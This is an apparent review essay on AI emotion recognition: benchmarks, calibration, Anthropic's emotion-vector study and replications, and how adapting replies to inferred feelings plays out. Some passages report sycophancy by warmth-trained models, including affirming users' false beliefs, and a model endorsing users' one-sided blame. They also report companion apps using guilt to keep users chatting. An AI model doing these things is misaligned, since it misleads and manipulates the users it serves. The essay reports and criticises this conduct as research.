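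Language models may also have stereotypes about disability. Okawa and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 405B to name the emotion in a scenario as if it were a physically disabled person, and 26.5 percent of all its answers, across all the emotions tested, were "frustration". It often labelled negative emotions as shame when it answered as an Asian person and as guilt when it answered as a Hindu. These results show how the model portrays these groups, not how accurately it reads real people's emotions. But they suggest a risk for assistants that remember personal details, which might label a user as frustrated more often after the user mentions using a wheelchair.

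### In defence of measuring perception

Developers can answer much of this criticism by saying they never set out to detect what people feel. *Empaths at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025), an entry in a competition on recognising emotion in text, has "perceived emotions" in its title. Hume AI similarly says its products measure expression.

This is a good defence for some uses. Someone about to send a complaint may want to know whether it sounds hostile, and a company making synthetic voices needs to know whether listeners will find them warm. In both cases, the right people to ask are readers or listeners rather than the writer or speaker. Li and colleagues accept outside annotators for similar reasons in tasks such as detecting toxic comments.

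A label of perceived emotion is incomplete unless it specifies who perceived it. In Dorn and colleagues' study, the programs usually agreed better with annotators from outside the African American community than with those inside it. Calling such a program's output "perceived anger" would be misleading if the writer's friends, who were the intended readers, would have taken the tweet as a joke.

The word "perceived" also tends to disappear as a system gets built. The prompt in the Empaths entry begins by describing the language model as an expert at detecting emotions in text. When a manager later sees "anger: 0.8" on a screen, there is little to show that the figure came from strangers' impressions. If the manager then disciplines an employee for being angry, or an assistant apologises to a user for upsetting them, that response relies on a claim about feelings that the developer said the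 product doesn't make.

A developer could avoid much of this by having the system say how readers like its annotators would label a message, for example "about six in ten American readers would call this message annoyed". The developer could test that claim by showing the message to more American readers, whereas testing "this user is annoyed" would require asking the user.

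## What language models represent about a user's feelings

A specialised emotion classifier learns from labelled examples, but a general-purpose language model can judge emotions without special training. It has learned to predict text that people wrote, and its predictions improve if it captures how annoyed customers write differently from satisfied ones. Researchers score these models' answers and examine the internal activity that produces them. A model can score well without internally representing what the user feels.

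### How well models infer emotions from text, voice and images

Language models now outscore the average person on written tests of emotional intelligence. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five standard tests to six models, including ChatGPT-o1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models averaged 81 percent, compared with 56 percent for the people in the original validation studies. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that large models also outscored people, including psychology students, on tests of cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what someone else feels. But these tests have an answer key, which a user's message lacks.

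Models do less well when they have to work out an emotion from how someone appraises a situation. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (Yeo and Jaidka, 2025) tested four small models on stories based on the prisoner's dilemma, varying the outcome, how fair it seemed and who was responsible. Given a list of six emotions, the models chose the expected one between 52 and 58 percent of the time. They tended to confuse anger with disappointment, and some rated anger high whenever a story mentioned unfairness, whatever the outcome. The expected answers came from appraisal theory, so a "wrong" answer might still match what some players would feel.

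Hidden emotions are even harder to identify, and none of the nine models that Lv and colleagues tested identified more than 38.3 percent of them in English. Most of the models also overestimated how serious a crisis was when the signals conflicted. For example, several assigned a raised risk to someone who complained about stress at work but was looking forward to a holiday. Overestimating risk is safer than underestimating it, but it adds to the false alarms that any detector of rare distress produces.

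*Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* (Piterman, Dery and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's Gemini models with people on a validated set of recordings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | People | Gemini Pro 2 | Gemini Flash 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of voice | 45 | 47 | 45 |
| All gestures | 77 | 71 | 65 |
| Positive gestures | 76 | 85 | 80 |
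| Negative gestures | 77 | 59 | 51 |

The models matched people on tone of voice but missed many negative gestures. They often mistook sadness for disgust and never recognised the gestures for "hurt". Google has released better models since, so the gap may have narrowed. For still images, Piterman and colleagues cite studies in which ChatGPT-4o beat people at choosing the word that describes the expression in a pair of eyes. They also warn that choosing from a list of words may inflate such scores, as it does for human observers.

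Text models often err in the opposite direction. Among the four language models that Inoshita and colleagues tested, Qwen3-8B was the exception and chose "neutral" too often. A developer would therefore need to measure and correct the bias separately for each model and kind of input.

Inoshita and colleagues also found that models agree with human readers mainly on emotions signalled by particular words. The correlation between the models' and the readers' use of a label was .59 to .76 for gratitude, but only .05 to .18 for realisation. In a second dataset, where readers had rated sentences for valence and arousal, GPT-5.4-mini's ratings correlated with theirs at .67 for valence and .34 for arousal. An assistant is therefore more likely to recognise that a message sounds unpleasant than to recognise how worked up its writer sounds.

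All of these results depend on who supplied the labels treated as correct, and outsiders' labels often differ from the writer's own, as they did in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*. In *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), three expert coders compared the emotion a writer had disclosed with the one a language model had inferred from the text. By majority vote, they preferred the model's answer in 43.7 percent of cases and the writer's in 40 percent, though they often disagreed with one another. They tended to choose the model's answer because it was more specific and fitted textbook definitions better. Neither quality makes a label more accurate about what the writer felt, which the coders could judge only from the text.

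Checking a label with a second model doesn't help much. *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026) had three people and three language models check the emotion labels of 1,350 passages. The models all agreed on 85.2 percent of the passages, but their majority verdict matched the human majority only 58.1 percent of the time. When all three models agreed, the match rose only to 65.8 percent.

### How confident the models are

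Researchers often summarise how badly calibrated a model is with its expected calibration error. They sort its judgements into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here *n* is the number of judgements in a group and *N* is the total. The invented program from the earlier calibration example, which was right 70 percent of the time when it reported 95 percent confidence, has an error of .4 × 0 + .4 × .10 + .2 × .25 = .09.

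The six open models in *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding* did worse than this invented program, with errors from .149 to .232. The probabilities they assigned to their own answers about emotions averaged between .92 and .998, but only 71 to 84 percent of the answers were right. When the prompt asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 5, some of the same models were underconfident. Llama-3.1-8B's ratings averaged .47 when converted to a scale from 0 to 1, although it was right 84 percent of the time. A developer who wants to show users a confidence figure therefore can't assume that either the probabilities or the ratings match how often a model is right.

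Part of the problem comes from turning language models into chatbots. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports that training models to follow instructions makes their calibration worse, and the chat format makes it worse still. Models were up to 26 percent more confident in their own answer than in the same answer from a user. Presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it reduced the overconfidence without retraining. These general tests were not about emotion, but a developer could easily try the same method on emotion labels.

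Another option is to estimate uncertainty from the model's internal activity. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, report that the internal arrangement of emotion representations in three open models can be used to produce calibrated uncertainty when classifying emotions.

### How Anthropic found emotion vectors

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of that internal arrangement. The researchers work at Anthropic and studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's own models.

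They began with a list of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "desperate" and "calm", and had the model write short stories in which a character experiences each emotion. With 12 stories on each of 100 topics, this came to 1,200 stories per emotion. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity at each token (a word or part of a word). For each story, they averaged the activity from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion *e* is

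*v*(*e*) = average over the stories about *e* − average over all the emotions

Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers and there were three emotions. Angry stories average (5, 2), sad ones (1, 2) and calm ones (0, 2), so the overall average is (2, 2). Subtracting this from the average for angry stories gives the anger vector, (3, 0). Its second number is 0 because that average was the same for every emotion, and might have reflected only that all the texts were stories.

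Sofroniew and colleagues also removed patterns prominent in emotionally neutral dialogues. They then measured how closely the model's activity on new text pointed in each vector's direction. The vectors were active on passages that depicted the corresponding emotion and on messages that implied it without naming it. For example, the "sad" vector became active when a user wrote that their dog of fourteen years had died that morning.

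The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for 26 percent of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15 percent and separated serene states from angry or playful ones. For the 45 words that people had rated in an earlier study, position on the first component had a correlation of .81 with rated valence, and position on the second had a correlation of .66 with rated arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't find this surprising, and they expected that a much simpler program for representing word meanings might show a similar structure.

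They also found that artificially strengthening a vector changes the model's behavior. They call such effects "functional emotions" without claiming that the model feels anything.

### Whose emotion a vector represents

A developer can't tell from an active anger vector who is angry. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, randomly assigning each an emotion. They extracted one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever was speaking and another for the emotion of the other party. The two sets pointed in nearly orthogonal, or unrelated, directions, so a developer can infer almost nothing about activity along one from activity along the other.

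However, the model did not keep separate representations for users and assistants. It represented a user's anger during the user's turn much as it represented the assistant's anger during the assistant's turn. The results were similar when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2". The original vectors, which came from stories about fictional characters, also resembled those for the current speaker. The model seems to use the same representations for any character, though the researchers can't rule out that their method missed one specific to the assistant.

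To track a user's anger, a developer would therefore need one vector while the model reads the user's message and another while it writes the reply. The second would be an imperfect measure, because vectors for the other party's emotions also seem to reflect how the current speaker might react.

The researchers also wrote eight messages that an assistant should answer with a different emotion from the user's. In one, a user complains that the last response was useless. Activity at the end of the user's message correlated only .11 with activity just before the reply. The "loving" vector rose before the reply in all eight cases, whatever the user had expressed. Measuring the model just before the reply would therefore reveal more about the reply's tone than about the user.

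Emotion vectors are also local, meaning that they track whichever emotion matters most for the text the model is reading or writing at that moment. Someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the model's "sad" vector may not stay active. The model can still retrieve the information later. When a text said that one person felt one emotion and another person felt a different one, a later mention of either person reactivated the matching vector. So if the "sad" vector is inactive by a user's tenth message, that doesn't show that the user has cheered up or that the model can no longer use the bad news. If a developer averaged the "angry" vector over a whole conversation, the result would mix the user's anger with that of anyone the user had described and with the tone of the assistant's own replies.

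Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting record of a speaker's mood. They generated dialogues in which a character had a specified emotion and expressed it, hid it or talked about something else, then trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the model's activity. With 15 emotions to choose from, random guessing would be right 6.7 percent of the time. On dialogues kept out of training, the classifier identified 76 percent of hidden emotions and 71 percent of openly expressed ones.

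The classifier then failed on ordinary documents. Its strongest signals were weak and came from passages with little discernible emotion. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. Its slightly better score on hidden emotions than on expressed ones might have been a warning. A company could truthfully advertise such a classifier as 76 percent accurate at detecting hidden feelings, even though it would be useless on real conversations.

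### A user who feels great after eight grams of painkiller

A vector that responds to the right words may still reflect a judgement about the situation rather than what the person feels. In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' tests, a user writes that they feel really great, that they have taken some Tylenol and their pain is gone, and that they would like help getting more. The researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000.

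The "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, and the difference was greatest just before the reply. This difference appeared only in the later layers (stages of processing), after the model had combined the number with the rest of the message. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a similar test in which the "afraid" vector rises and the "calm" vector falls as the dose increases.

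The user in the first test shows no sign of fear and describes the moment as a happy one, so a monitoring screen that translated the vector into "user: terrified" would be wrong under either theory of emotion. Alarm is still appropriate, because eight grams of the drug is dangerous however the user feels. An assistant needs to distinguish "this dose is dangerous" from "this person is frightened", which it can't do from a vector called "terrified".

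### Replications in open models

Several teams have since repeated parts of the study on models whose internal workings anyone can inspect. The closest replication, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026), used 205,200 new stories written by Claude to study a version of Google's Gemma-2-27B that had not been trained as an assistant. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) studied two smaller models and had each write a set of stories. The table gives the correlations between the first two components and human ratings.

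| Model | Author of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | .81 | .66 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | .72 | .67 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | .72 | .17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | .76 | .45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | .79 | .21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | .83 | .41 |

The figures for the two smaller models are somewhat inflated because van der Ben and colleagues report the best layer for each. Valence still appears in every model, but whether arousal appears depends on the stories. Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated even in Gemma-2-27B, because it appeared as a separate component only in the later layers and with all 171 words. In random sets of 27 words, the typical correlation fell to .43.

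Hollowell also confirmed that some of the structure comes from the meanings of words alone. Before Gemma had processed any context, its representations of the emotion words already correlated at .48 with human valence ratings, but only at .18 with arousal ratings.

Reading a vector word by word is risky. When Hollowell ran the Gemma vectors over 47,274 ordinary documents, the passages they picked out generally suited the emotion, but at least 52 percent of the vectors peaked on tokens that don't express a concept. Even when a document contained the emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1 percent of the time. A tool that highlighted the "angriest" word in a user's message would often highlight the wrong one.

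Some vectors also stood out more clearly than others from the noise of ordinary text. "Playful", "lazy" and "amused" stood out most, while "troubled", "upset", "unhappy" and "hurt" stood out least, perhaps because mild distress is so common in ordinary writing. Unfortunately, the feelings in the second group are probably the most important for an assistant to notice.

A model may also contain information about emotion without relying on it much. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) extracted eight emotion vectors from two small Qwen models in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* A simple classifier that saw only a tweet's scores on these vectors could tell positive from negative tweets about 90 percent of the time. The researchers then removed the vectors from the models' activity and had the models classify the tweets. Accuracy fell more than when they removed random directions of matched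 strength, by 2.4 percentage points in one model and 1.1 in the other. On film reviews, the extra loss was smaller and could have been due to chance. They conclude that they haven't established a uniquely emotional mechanism.

### Emotion families and sharp categories

Okawa and colleagues studied how models organise emotions by looking at their answers instead of their internal activity. They collected 5,000 descriptions of situations, prompted several models to complete each with an emotion word, and recorded the probability of each of 135 words. For every pair of words *a* and *b*, they measured the overlap by multiplying the two probabilities in each situation and adding up the results:

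*C*(*a*, *b*) = Σ *p*(*a*) × *p*(*b*)

Suppose 40 percent of the total overlap for "optimism" is with "joy", but only 10 percent of the total for "joy" is with "optimism". The model then usually gives some probability to "joy" when "optimism" fits, but not the other way round. If 40 percent is above a preset threshold, the method places optimism under joy as a more specific form of it.

GPT-2, a small early model, produced no meaningful hierarchy of emotions. Llama 3.1 produced increasingly elaborate hierarchies as its size grew from 8 to 405 billion parameters, and their groups resembled an "emotion wheel" that psychologists derived from human judgements in 1987. This helps explain why the largest Llama model rarely named the exact emotion in a scenario but usually chose one from the right group.

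A model can arrange emotions much as people do but show too little variation within each one. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University tested this in *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026). They wrote 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions and asked 72 Americans and eight models to imagine being in them. The prompt named the emotion, and both groups rated each situation on 17 appraisals, such as how pleasant it was and how much effort it required.

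All eight models rated different cases of the same emotion more alike than people did, and different emotions further apart. A simple classifier for identifying the emotion from the ratings scored .63 to .80 out of 1 on the models' ratings, but only .26 on people's. The newest models, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, had the sharpest categories. Models from different companies also agreed with one another more than groups of people did.

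Some of this difference may come from the study's design. Each model rated every scenario, while about four different people rated each one and agreed only modestly. The human results therefore include disagreement between people as well as variety within each person's idea of guilt. The researchers controlled for sampling noise and found that individual differences were consistent, so the contrast probably isn't just error. A stricter comparison would have individual people rate all 270 scenarios, but each person would have to give 4,590 ratings.

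Removing the emotion word from the prompt made the models' categories less sharp, but they were still sharper than people's. Telling the models to answer as people of particular nationalities made almost no difference. In Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish versions from different stages of training, each emotion was already too uniform after the first stage. The distance between emotions grew most during a later stage that used reasoning-heavy texts, and the final training as an assistant changed little. Developers therefore probably can't fix the problem just by adjusting how a model chats.

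A model with too uniform a concept of guilt may misread a user who writes "I feel so guilty". One user may have forgotten their mother's birthday, while another may have kept a job when a friend lost theirs. The second did nothing wrong and couldn't have prevented the friend's job loss, but the model may treat both as responsible for a mistake.

### Which theory do the findings support?

A separate vector for each of 171 emotions is weak evidence for basic emotion theory, which predicts that emotions have distinct patterns, because the method would produce a vector for any word that researchers can build a set of stories around. Sofroniew and colleagues say that the method could extract many other concepts and that emotions have no special status. Averaging 1,200 stories also hides any variety among them. To learn whether the model represents anger as one thing or many, researchers would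 have to compare its activity across individual angry stories, for example to see whether anger at a funeral resembles anger in traffic.

The valence and arousal components mostly show that people write about pleasant and unpleasant feelings differently. The components don't favour either theory, because neither defines an emotion by those two dimensions alone.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) say they think Anthropic's researchers found abstract representations of what emotion words mean, not the states those words refer to. They cite evidence that the brain activity behind an emotion varies between people and occasions, because people assemble emotions anew each time by appraising the situation. A vector that is the same whenever fear comes up doesn't fit this account. Some basic emotion theorists would dispute the evidence about the brain, since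 statistical models can use brain scans to distinguish emotions more accurately than chance, but they could still accept that the vectors represent only the meanings of emotion words.

Basic emotion theory and constructionism both accept that people have emotion concepts and write about them. Whether the concept of anger describes an evolved state or helps to create the emotion, people would write about anger, and a model trained on their texts would learn the concept. Finding that concept in a model therefore doesn't favor either theory. A model can also learn a consistent concept of something that doesn't exist, as it presumably would of ghosts if it were trained on ghost stories.

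Sofroniew and colleagues say their findings resemble the theory of constructed emotion in some respects, because the model has no evolved circuits for emotion and learned its concepts from language and culture. The comparison is partly fair. The findings show that a system can learn a good deal about emotions from words alone, which constructionists would welcome. But a language model has no body to regulate, and the models in *Too Categorical to be Human* treat each emotion more like a fixed type than a varied population of instances.

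We may learn more about the theories from the people in that study than from the models. Their ratings of the same emotion varied widely between situations, as constructionists would expect. But this variation also fits the gradual boundaries that Cowen and Keltner describe, and the participants were imagining emotions rather than feeling them.

None of this shows whether a vector tracks what a user feels, because the evidence for the vectors comes from generated stories, test prompts and text labelled by people who didn't write it. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026), a study based on English Reddit comments, advises against using such representations to judge individuals, partly because people and cultures express emotion differently. To test the vectors on users, researchers would have to ask people what they were feeling as they sent ordinary messages, then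 compare the answers with the model's activity as it read those messages. Basic emotion theorists would also want bodily measurements, in case people misreport, but both they and constructionists could learn from the result.

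## What happens when a reply is adapted to an inferred feeling

An assistant can adapt its reply to a user's feelings without naming them or storing a label. It might open with sympathy, shorten its answer, hand the message to a more cautious model or show a helpline number. Any of these may help if the system has judged the user's feelings correctly, but each does a different kind of harm if it hasn't.

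### How current products adapt

The simplest kind of adaptation needs no inference. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes a menu where users choose more, less or the default amount of warmth. In its example about preparing for a job interview, the warmer reply opens with "You've got this", and the cooler one goes straight to company research. OpenAI says the setting changes the model's style but not its capabilities.

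Models also adapt to feelings when nobody has configured them to. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, researchers asked three models what a patient should do about an unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel that may never burst. Some of the imagined patients feared a rupture and others feared the treatment. Gemini 3 Pro opened with empathy in 85 percent of its replies to patients who feared a rupture and 40 percent of its replies to those who feared treatment. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 28 percent and 48 percent, though it offered patients who feared a rupture more validation later in the reply. GPT-5.4 showed almost no empathy to either group. A developer who switches models may therefore unintentionally change how an app treats frightened people.

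Voice assistants can respond to how something is said. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* describes "affective dialog", a setting meant to make a Gemini 2.5 voice model respond to the user's tone of voice and emotional expressions. The page doesn't state which feelings the model distinguishes or how often it gets them right. LiveKit's *Gemini Live API*, a guide for voice app developers, says to remove the option for Gemini 3.1, which didn't support it. Google's page says the setting doesn't apply to Gemini 3.8 either, but leaves unclear whether that model adapts to tone automatically or not at all. OpenAI's voice model gpt-realtime can pick up laughter and adjust its own tone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's real-time API picks up laughter, accents, and switches languages*.

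Other systems look for signs of distress. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router that could move a sensitive or emotional message to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Without that disclosure, someone who mentioned a bereavement in passing might have noticed only that the replies sounded different.

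OpenAI has since extended detection across conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that the company keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. In OpenAI's own tests, safe responses improved by 50 percent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39 percent when the signs were spread over several conversations. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so the 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes, which could carry a misreading from one conversation into the next.

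### Evidence that it helps

In some experiments, people find chatbots' messages more comforting than those written by other people. University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) summarises five studies with 1,233 participants, published in the journal *Emotion*. The researchers compared messages from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with messages from human participants, all responding to everyday situations such as missing a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. They didn't tell participants who wrote each message, though many guessed correctly. In situations involving anger and fear, participants found the chatbots' messages more supportive and felt better after them. In sad situations, the chatbots' and humans' messages worked equally well.

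*A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, apparently an earlier version of the paper, describes four of the studies and offers an explanation.

| Participants | What the study examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 279 | Strategies in the messages | Chatbots mostly used the same ones as people |
| 309 | Effect on feelings | Chatbots' messages improved them more |
| 196 | Acknowledging the person's feelings | Did not predict improvement; seeming supportive did |
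| 188 | Specific steps to take, such as a breathing technique | Explained the chatbots' advantage |

Neither summary reports effect sizes, so the chatbots' advantage could be small. The studies also tested comforting more than recognizing feelings, since the scenarios described the situation and the chatbots didn't have to infer it from a curt message. If practical steps account for most of the benefit, an assistant may not need to read feelings very precisely. A clear fix would help the spreadsheet user whether they were angry or only tired.

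In *Exploring human and AI emotional support through reframing of negative situations*, Li, Herderich and colleagues tested a related skill with 3,740 people. GPT-4 was better than trained humans at reappraisal, which means helping someone see a bad situation differently. It was also better in live conversations, where the person with the problem rated the help.

Acknowledging feelings may still affect whether people accept help from a machine. *Managing Anger* (2026), a working paper by Hanqiu Li and Margaret Shih, examines AI that helps employees reappraise whatever made them angry at work. People tend to distrust such help when they know it comes from AI. UCLA Anderson Review reports that this resistance fell when the AI acknowledged their feelings. The result is compatible with the Manchester finding, because participants there didn't know at first that a message came from a machine.

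A single comforting message also differs from regular company. Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk and colleagues compared daily conversations with a supportive chatbot to daily conversations with a randomly chosen human peer. The stranger did more to reduce loneliness, according to the title of beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

### Warmer models make more mistakes

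In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether warmth is only a matter of style. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared them with the original models on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

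The original models got between 4 and 35 percent of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average, with the largest increase in medicine (8.6 points) and the smallest in trivia (4.9). The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the averages in its main analysis.

Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal statements to the questions, such as the user saying they felt down. In another version, the user stated a wrong answer, for example that the capital of France was London.

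| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| A statement about what was at stake | 7.42 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.24 |
| Any emotion (average) | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness widened the gap by 60 percent, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. Overall, the warm models were about 40 percent more likely to affirm a false belief. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the research, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might reply that coughing is "an interesting response".

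The training itself doesn't seem to be the cause. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, neutral versions of the same replies, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models'. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on the knowledge test, so a company that ran only those tests would miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had weaker and less consistent effects, though one model's accuracy still fell by up to 14 points when users held false beliefs.

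These models date from 2024, and large companies may train theirs with more care. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that messages combining a feeling with a factual question may be rare in practice. Their warm models were warm to everyone, so they didn't test an assistant that turns warm only when it detects sadness. But the results give some reason to worry about such an assistant, because it would add warmth to the messages where warmth did the most damage.

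Anthropic reports a similar tension in its 4.5 generation of models, since replaced by newer ones. The company gave the models older conversations in which Claude may have been telling users what they wanted to hear, and checked whether they changed course. Haiku 4.5, whose training had emphasised pushing back, changed course 37 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for Opus 4.5. Anthropic had reduced pushback in Opus because users could find it excessive, and it thinks the results reflect a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. Opus still did very well on a different sycophancy test, so the trade-off may depend on the conversation.

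### Sympathy that turns into agreement

A sympathetic reply can mislead someone without stating anything false. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or looking for advice. The model answered each post once with no instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models scored the replies for soothing, reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing the poster's view of what had happened and who was to blame.

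The friend and therapist roles both made the model more soothing. As a friend, it endorsed more and reframed less than it did without instructions, and as a therapist it did the reverse. Venting also drew more endorsement than requests for advice, even after the researchers allowed for how negative the posts were and how much conflict they described.

In appraisal theory's terms, "that sounds exhausting" responds to a feeling, while "your manager set you up to fail" accepts an appraisal. The model has only one side of the story, so it has much less basis for accepting the appraisal. Sometimes the user's appraisal is correct, and a tenant whose landlord has illegally kept a deposit deserves to hear that. Chi and colleagues examined only first replies and didn't follow up with the writers, so the study can't show that endorsement made anyone angrier.

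Users' ratings probably won't show the difference. Ordinary raters noticed only 60 percent of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters both identified, and they found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful. A company that tunes its assistant to such ratings could increase endorsement without anyone noticing.

### What the different misreadings cost

Some people who sound upset mainly want information. In the aneurysm study, Gemini led with its recommendation in 30 percent of replies to patients who feared treatment, but in only 4.5 percent of replies to those who feared a rupture. A sentence or two of sympathy before the answer does little harm, and many frightened patients would welcome it, but sympathy becomes harmful when it replaces the answer.

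Correctly identifying someone's feelings isn't enough to know what they want. Simply Psychology's *Dynamics of interpersonal emotion regulation* summarises research on people sharing their problems with a listener. Listeners who judged the other person's feelings more accurately were better at matching the emotional support that person wanted, but accuracy didn't help them match other kinds of support. Common Sense Media tested how Claude responds to teenagers and concluded that a general-purpose assistant can't reliably choose between informing, listening and referring someone elsewhere for help.

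An assistant that treats bluntness as hostility may do nothing worse than apologise to someone who wasn't annoyed. The potential harm is greater if a customer-service system moves "angry" customers to another queue or ends their chats. The classifiers that Dorn and colleagues tested mislabelled African American English as angry much more often than general American English. If the system used such a classifier, it would move or cut off speakers of that dialect more often, and they would have no easy way to find out why.

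Distress is easier to miss when the person sounds calm. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 responded appropriately to about 99 percent of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. In longer conversations, where the severity varied and some users revealed their situation gradually, the rates were 86 and 78 percent. The tests differ in more than length, so the drop has several possible causes. Tone alone would be a poor guide in either test. The user in Anthropic's Tylenol example was cheerful despite being in serious danger, and someone may calmly ask how to transfer a dog's registration to a friend a week after writing that they see no reason to go on.

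The opposite mistake is to flag someone who is well, and where distress is rare, even an accurate detector will do this often. The harm depends on what the flag triggers. Anthropic designed its classifier to flag fiction about suicide as well as real distress, so a novelist may see a banner with helpline details, which does almost no harm. Notifying a relative can do much more. OpenAI tries to limit this harm by warning the user before it sends any notification and by leaving out details of the chat. The relative learns only that self-harm came up in a worrying way, which protects the user's privacy but leaves the relative without the context to judge whether the alert is mistaken.

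A company can also use an inferred mood against the user, in which case an accurate inference may do more harm than a wrong one. In 2017 The Australian reported on a leaked document in which Facebook told advertisers it could identify when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook replied that it didn't offer tools for targeting people by their emotional state. The evidence about keeping people online is more direct. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. In the paper's experiments, such replies kept people chatting longer, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Detecting a goodbye takes no emotion recognition, but an app that could also detect loneliness could use guilt when it was most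 likely to work.

### Can naming a feeling change it?

Constructionists have reason to worry that an assistant could help create a user's frustration by saying "You sound frustrated." Psychologists have studied parts of this question in research on affect labelling and suggestion.

Affect labelling, or putting a feeling into words, often seems to calm people. In *Putting Feelings Into Words*, Lieberman and colleagues (2007) scanned the brains of people looking at emotional faces. Amygdala activity was lower when participants chose an emotion word for the face than when they chose a name suited to the person's gender, but they were labelling somebody else's expression. Kircanski, Lieberman and Craske (2012) came closer to ordinary life by having people with a fear of spiders describe their own fear as they approached a live tarantula. A week later, these people sweated less near a tarantula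 than people who had used other techniques, although they didn't report being less afraid.

Naming a feeling can also make it harder to feel better by reinterpreting the situation. Nook, Satpute and Ochsner (2021) showed people unpleasant pictures and asked some of them to name their feelings before trying to see the pictures differently. Those people ended up feeling worse than people who reinterpreted the pictures without naming their feelings first. Constructionists would expect this if a name makes a vague feeling more definite and harder to reinterpret. This may matter for assistants, which often name a feeling in the first sentence of a reply and suggest another way to look at the problem in the second.

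The research on suggestion is older and more disputed. In 1962 Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer injected people with adrenaline and put each in a room with an actor who behaved either playfully or angrily. People who didn't know what the injection would do tended to take on the actor's mood, as though looking for an explanation of their racing hearts. Two attempts to reproduce the result failed in 1979, and people with unexplained arousal mostly felt bad whatever the actor did. In 2008 Kristen Lindquist and Barrett had people think about fear, anger or something neutral, then used music to put them in an unpleasant mood. Those who had thought about fear became more wary of risk. This result is closer to what the theory predicts, but it comes from a small laboratory study that measured judgements of risk.

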